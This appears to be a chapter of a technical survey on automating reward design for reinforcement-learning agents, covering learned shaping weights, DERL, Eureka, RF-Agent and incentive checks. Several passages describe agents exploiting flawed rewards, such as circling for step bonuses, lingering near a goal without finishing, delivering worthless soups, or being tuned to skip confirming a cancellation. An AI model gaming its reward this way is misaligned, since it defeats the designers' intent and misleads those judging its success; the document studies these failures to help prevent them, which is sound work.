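Most of the step rewards described so far used numbers that a designer chose, such as a weight of 0.5 on a judge's score, and these choices can backfire. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a language model to turn written process descriptions into formal models. When they raised the weight on correct syntax from a third of the reward to 60%, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662.

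There are two ways to automate the choice. An outer loop can adjust the weights according to how well the trained agent does, or a language model can write the whole reward function and revise it after each training run.

### Adjusting the weights in an outer loop

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a bonus f that a designer has already written and learn how much of it to use. The agent trains on:

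true reward + z × f

The weight z can differ between states and actions. The inner loop trains the agent on this combined reward. The outer loop then moves z in the direction that would have earned the agent more true reward, which excludes the bonus. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the wider idea of tuning rewards by gradient ascent to work from 2010.

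Suppose a research agent is ready to answer. Answering earns a true reward of 1, while opening another page earns only a bonus of 1.5z. The agent answers with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is its preference for answering and σ turns any number into a probability. If p′ is the probability after the inner update, each round makes two changes:

inner loop: θ increases by 4 × p(1 − p) × (1 − 1.5z)

outer loop: z decreases by 2 × p′(1 − p′) × 4p(1 − p) × 1.5

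The 4 and the 2 are step sizes. With p starting at 50% and z at 1, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Weight z | Reward for another page | Chance of answering after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +1.50 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.29 | +0.44 | 51% |
| 3 | −0.41 | −0.61 | 84% |

In the first round, the bonus is worth more than the answer, so the agent answers less often and the outer loop cuts the weight. The weight keeps falling past zero, because penalising extra pages teaches the agent to answer faster than ignoring them does. The cuts shrink only as the agent approaches certainty.

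In a real environment, nobody has a formula for how z affects the agent, so Hu and colleagues try three ways to approximate it. The simplest feeds the weights to the agent as an input. The second traces how the weights changed the agent's latest update, and the third traces how they changed all its updates so far. With the two tracing methods, a weight rises where the bonus and the true reward push the agent's parameters in the same direction, and falls where they push in opposite directions.

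They tested this on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. In one test, the shaping reward subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's tilt, which is what the agent should do. Agents trained with this reward at full weight did badly throughout training. With learned weights, agents in the continuous-action version kept the pole up for about 130 to 180 steps, depending on the approximation. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

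Learning was faster with a single weight for the whole environment than with separate weights when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights did better when the reward was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left. A reward for lookups is more like this mixed case, since only some lookups are useful.

### Searching for a formula for language-model agents

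Tracing the effect of a weight through the training of a large language model takes a lot of computation. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, avoid this by treating each complete training run as one trial. In their method, DERL, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters writes formulas that combine four scores. One records whether the agent succeeded, and the others are the average step scores from the first, middle and last third of the rollout. A rule-based check supplies the step scores. One such formula is:

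success + (first × middle) / 2 − last / 3

In each outer step, the model writes eight formulas, and DERL trains a separate agent with each one. It measures each agent's success on a validation set split off from the training tasks. It then uses GRPO to make the model more likely to write formulas like those that produced the best agents.

The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, averaged over four runs. ScienceWorld is a text game based on school science experiments.

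| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar task types | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar task types | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 71.1% | 29.7% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Plain average of the four scores | 85.4% | 30.5% | 31.3% | 18.0% |
| DERL, one formula | 89.1% | 65.0% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 88.3% | 76.4% | 95.3% | 31.3% |

On familiar ALFWorld tasks, most of the gain came from having step scores at all. The search added less than four points there, but made a much larger difference on new task types. The 95.3% on ScienceWorld is hard to explain, because switching formulas twice during training more than doubled success on familiar task types but hardly changed it on new ones.

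DERL does not solve the credit assignment problem. Its formula gives one number for the whole rollout, so GRPO still encourages or discourages every turn equally. The search also takes a lot of compute. On ALFWorld, it trains eight agents in each of 16 outer steps, for a total of 128 training runs of 40 epochs each, while the final agent trains for 100 epochs. Using a new formula each round takes less compute, about as much as eight full training runs.

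On grade-school mathematics problems, Cheng, Li and colleagues compared three ways of writing reward formulas with the same search budget. Formulas from their trained model led to 79.2% accuracy, those from GPT-4o with the previous scores in its prompt to 77.2%, and those from random search to 76.5%. The outcome reward alone gave 75.8%. They also reversed the sign of one score, so that correct formatting lowered it, and the trained model gave that score a negative coefficient.

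Some two-level methods for language models tune something other than the reward. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adjusts how much each example conversation counts in training.

### Reward functions written by a language model

The best-known system that writes rewards is Eureka (2023), which NVIDIA released for simulated robots. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. Eureka gives GPT-4 the source code of the environment and prompts it to write a batch of reward functions in Python. It trains an agent on each function, keeps the best one, and summarises in text how each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses this summary to write the next batch. On most tasks, these rewards did better than those written by human experts.

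Eureka builds each batch on the best function so far, so it can get stuck on an approach that has no room to improve. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every draft in a tree, together with its training results. Their search favours branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. It then asks the language model for one of five kinds of revision:

- add or remove a part of the reward
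- change the weights
- borrow parts from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree
- reason about the series of drafts that led to this one
- write something structurally different

They tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated control tasks. On seven of them, RF-Agent, Eureka and Revolve each wrote 80 draft reward functions. Revolve combines functions from a population. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a sparse reward scores 0 and an expert's reward scores 1.

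| Method | GPT-4o-mini, all seven tasks | GPT-4o-mini, without the cabinet | GPT-4o, all seven tasks | GPT-4o, without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet-opening task dominates the published averages. The expert's reward scored only 0.11 on that task and the sparse reward 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes almost 11 on the common scale. The columns that exclude this task are calculated from the scores on the other six. RF-Agent still comes first in them, but with GPT-4o its lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.68 to 0.15. For Revolve with GPT-4o-mini, the task scores imply an average of about 1.06, but the published average is 0.67.

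On the other ten tasks, which require two robot hands, each method generated 512 draft rewards. RF-Agent matched the experts' rewards even on tasks such as stacking blocks, where Eureka and Revolve did less than half as well. But like them, it has to train an agent for every draft.

To test how reliable such searches are, Cardenoso and Caarls ran both Eureka and their own method, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five control tasks. On average, the rewards from both methods did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. Only the best of ten runs could beat the default, and LEARN-Opt's best run did so on three tasks. A designer who runs such a search once should therefore compare the result with a simple existing reward before using it.

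LEARN-Opt is meant to remove Eureka's need for a human-written success measure. A language model writes three evaluation programs from a task description, and their combined votes determine the best draft. But Cardenoso and Caarls used their own success measures to pick the best of the ten runs, so the step that made the method competitive still depended on a human definition of success. They also picked that run using the same test results they report for it, which makes the best-of-ten scores somewhat too high.

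### Common mistakes in generated rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines reward functions that language models wrote for grid puzzles, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Two mistakes recurred. Some functions gave so much reward for routine steps that finishing hardly mattered, and others contained errors about the environment, such as confusing the codes for different actions. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts.

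The proposed remedy is to train an agent for 500 episodes and check for warning signs, such as an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. The language model then revises its reward function, up to three times. The table shows average success rates on two puzzles.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using reward and success figures | 68.6% | 11.5% |
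| The same, plus a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The general list seems to account for much of the improvement. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the two conditions differ by no more than the variation between runs. In a stricter test, the first drafts also had the list and a full description of the environment. Revision then showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of the six comparisons, which covered three language models and two puzzles. A better first prompt may therefore achieve much of what repeated training runs do.

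The warnings can also be wrong. An agent making real progress can collect step rewards long before it first finishes a task, which can trigger the check for high reward with low success. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing that check raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o divide a robot task into subtasks and write a function that estimates progress from the robot's state, instead of writing a complete reward. The agent's reward is the change in this estimate, as in potential-based shaping, plus a bonus for success. When the researchers instead gave the agent the estimate itself as reward at every step, its total reward kept rising while its success rate rose and then fell. Under that rule, an agent can collect reward by staying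 at an advanced stage of the task without finishing.

### Measuring incentives before training

A designer can find some of these mistakes without training an agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, replay a recorded situation with two different actions and calculate how much more the candidate reward gives for one than for the other. If the wrong action earns more, the reward creates a bad incentive.

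They used this check on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The game's built-in shaping reward gives 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even if it doesn't match the order, so picking up a worthless soup earned 5 points more than standing still. Agents trained on this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless.

The same calculation would have revealed the mistake in Modecrua and colleagues' first airline rewards, which rewarded a wrongful cancellation more than a refusal. This check needs only one situation and someone who knows the right action, whereas calibrating rewards by their correlation with success requires a batch of finished rollouts to detect the problem.

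Removing a bad incentive does not guarantee that the agent will learn. When a language model changed the Overcooked reward to penalise worthless soups, the agents delivered nothing. They began to succeed after the model also added shared credit for putting ingredients in the pot and a small penalty for picking up a dish too early.

Urgun and Gungor compared language models that revised rewards with and without these measurements. In a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other, the resulting agents scored 87.2 with the measurements and 37.3 without them. A search in the style of Eureka reached 65.1. With twice as much training, the lead of the reward revised with measurements over the Eureka-style reward shrank from 22 points to 5, which is within the variation between runs. In a second kitchen, the measurements made little difference (380.4 with them, 372.1 without). Each search ran only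 once, so luck in the search could also explain part of these gaps.

Who received the reward mattered more than any of these differences. When only the cook who filled the pot was rewarded for an ingredient, the score fell to 0.4, although the team's total reward for the same actions was unchanged. The other cook received no reward for supplying ingredients and largely stopped supplying them. A language-model system that gives separate rewards to several roles could have the same problem.

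### Rewards that suit one stage of training

A reward that helps an agent early in training may hold it back once it is competent. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly with a different reward, and comparing the copies' success. The resulting ranking of rewards was unreliable while the agent was weak, because the agent had not yet reached the situations in which the rewards differ. A short test at the start of training can therefore pick the wrong reward.

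The cabinet-task experiment compared a reward closely tied to success with schedules that began with a denser reward. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Schedule | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Success-based reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the dense reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
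| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounts for most of the difference in the best score but not in the final score. Warm-up length also matters a lot. Three simple rules that chose the reward automatically during training reached best scores of only 0.05 to 0.11, worse than never switching.

When language models wrote the rewards, the best schedule depended on the set of candidates. For one set, a warm-up chosen on some runs reached 0.800 on new ones, versus 0.211 without a warm-up. For another, the paper gives two different results for the chosen schedule, 0.298 and 0.125, so it is unclear whether choosing a schedule helped. Every method reached the maximum score on a second robot task and none succeeded on a third, so the schedules could not be compared on either task.

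### The cost of retraining a language-model agent

Most of this evidence comes from robot simulators and games, where training is fast. Cardenoso and Caarls simulated 4,096 robots in parallel. Zhang, Gao and colleagues could train five agents on a robot task in about an hour with four graphics cards. In contrast, one training run for the film-trailer agent described earlier used 6,400 rollouts of up to 100 turns each. Testing 80 candidate rewards for that agent would take 512,000 rollouts, even with one run each.

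DERL shows that an outer loop can help small language-model agents in text games. None of the experiments above tested automatically written rewards for individual turns in customer service, software repair or web tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* explicitly excludes open-ended language-model agents from its claims. Measuring incentives on recorded conversations is the easiest of these methods to transfer, because it requires no training, but it hasn't been tried in those three areas either.

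### Overfitting to the measure of success

An outer loop needs a measure of success that is precise and correct. If it is imprecise, the search favors rewards that scored well by luck. Suppose 80 candidate rewards are equally good, and each produces an agent that succeeds half the time on 50 validation tasks. Each measured success rate has a standard error of about seven points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 80 will score about 67% on average, although its true rate is 50%.

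Fresh tests can reveal this error. Cheng, Li and colleagues train a new agent with the chosen formula and test it on tasks that the search never used. Urgun and Gungor repeat training with new random seeds. In one of their tasks, when a second training run was included, neither search without incentive measurements had found a reward that beat the starting one. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a validation score in the outer loop itself to find rewards that train agents to generalise better.

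New tasks do not help if the measure is wrong in the same way on all of them. Suppose a designer adds a bonus for asking airline customers to confirm a cancellation, and an outer loop tunes the bonus's weight to raise the pass rate on a database check that ignores whether the agent asked. Each question uses up a turn and gives the simulated customer another chance to make a mistake, so agents that skip it may pass the check slightly more often. The outer loop would then lower the weight, possibly below zero, and train the agent not to ask. This change would look like an improvement on every new task with the same check.
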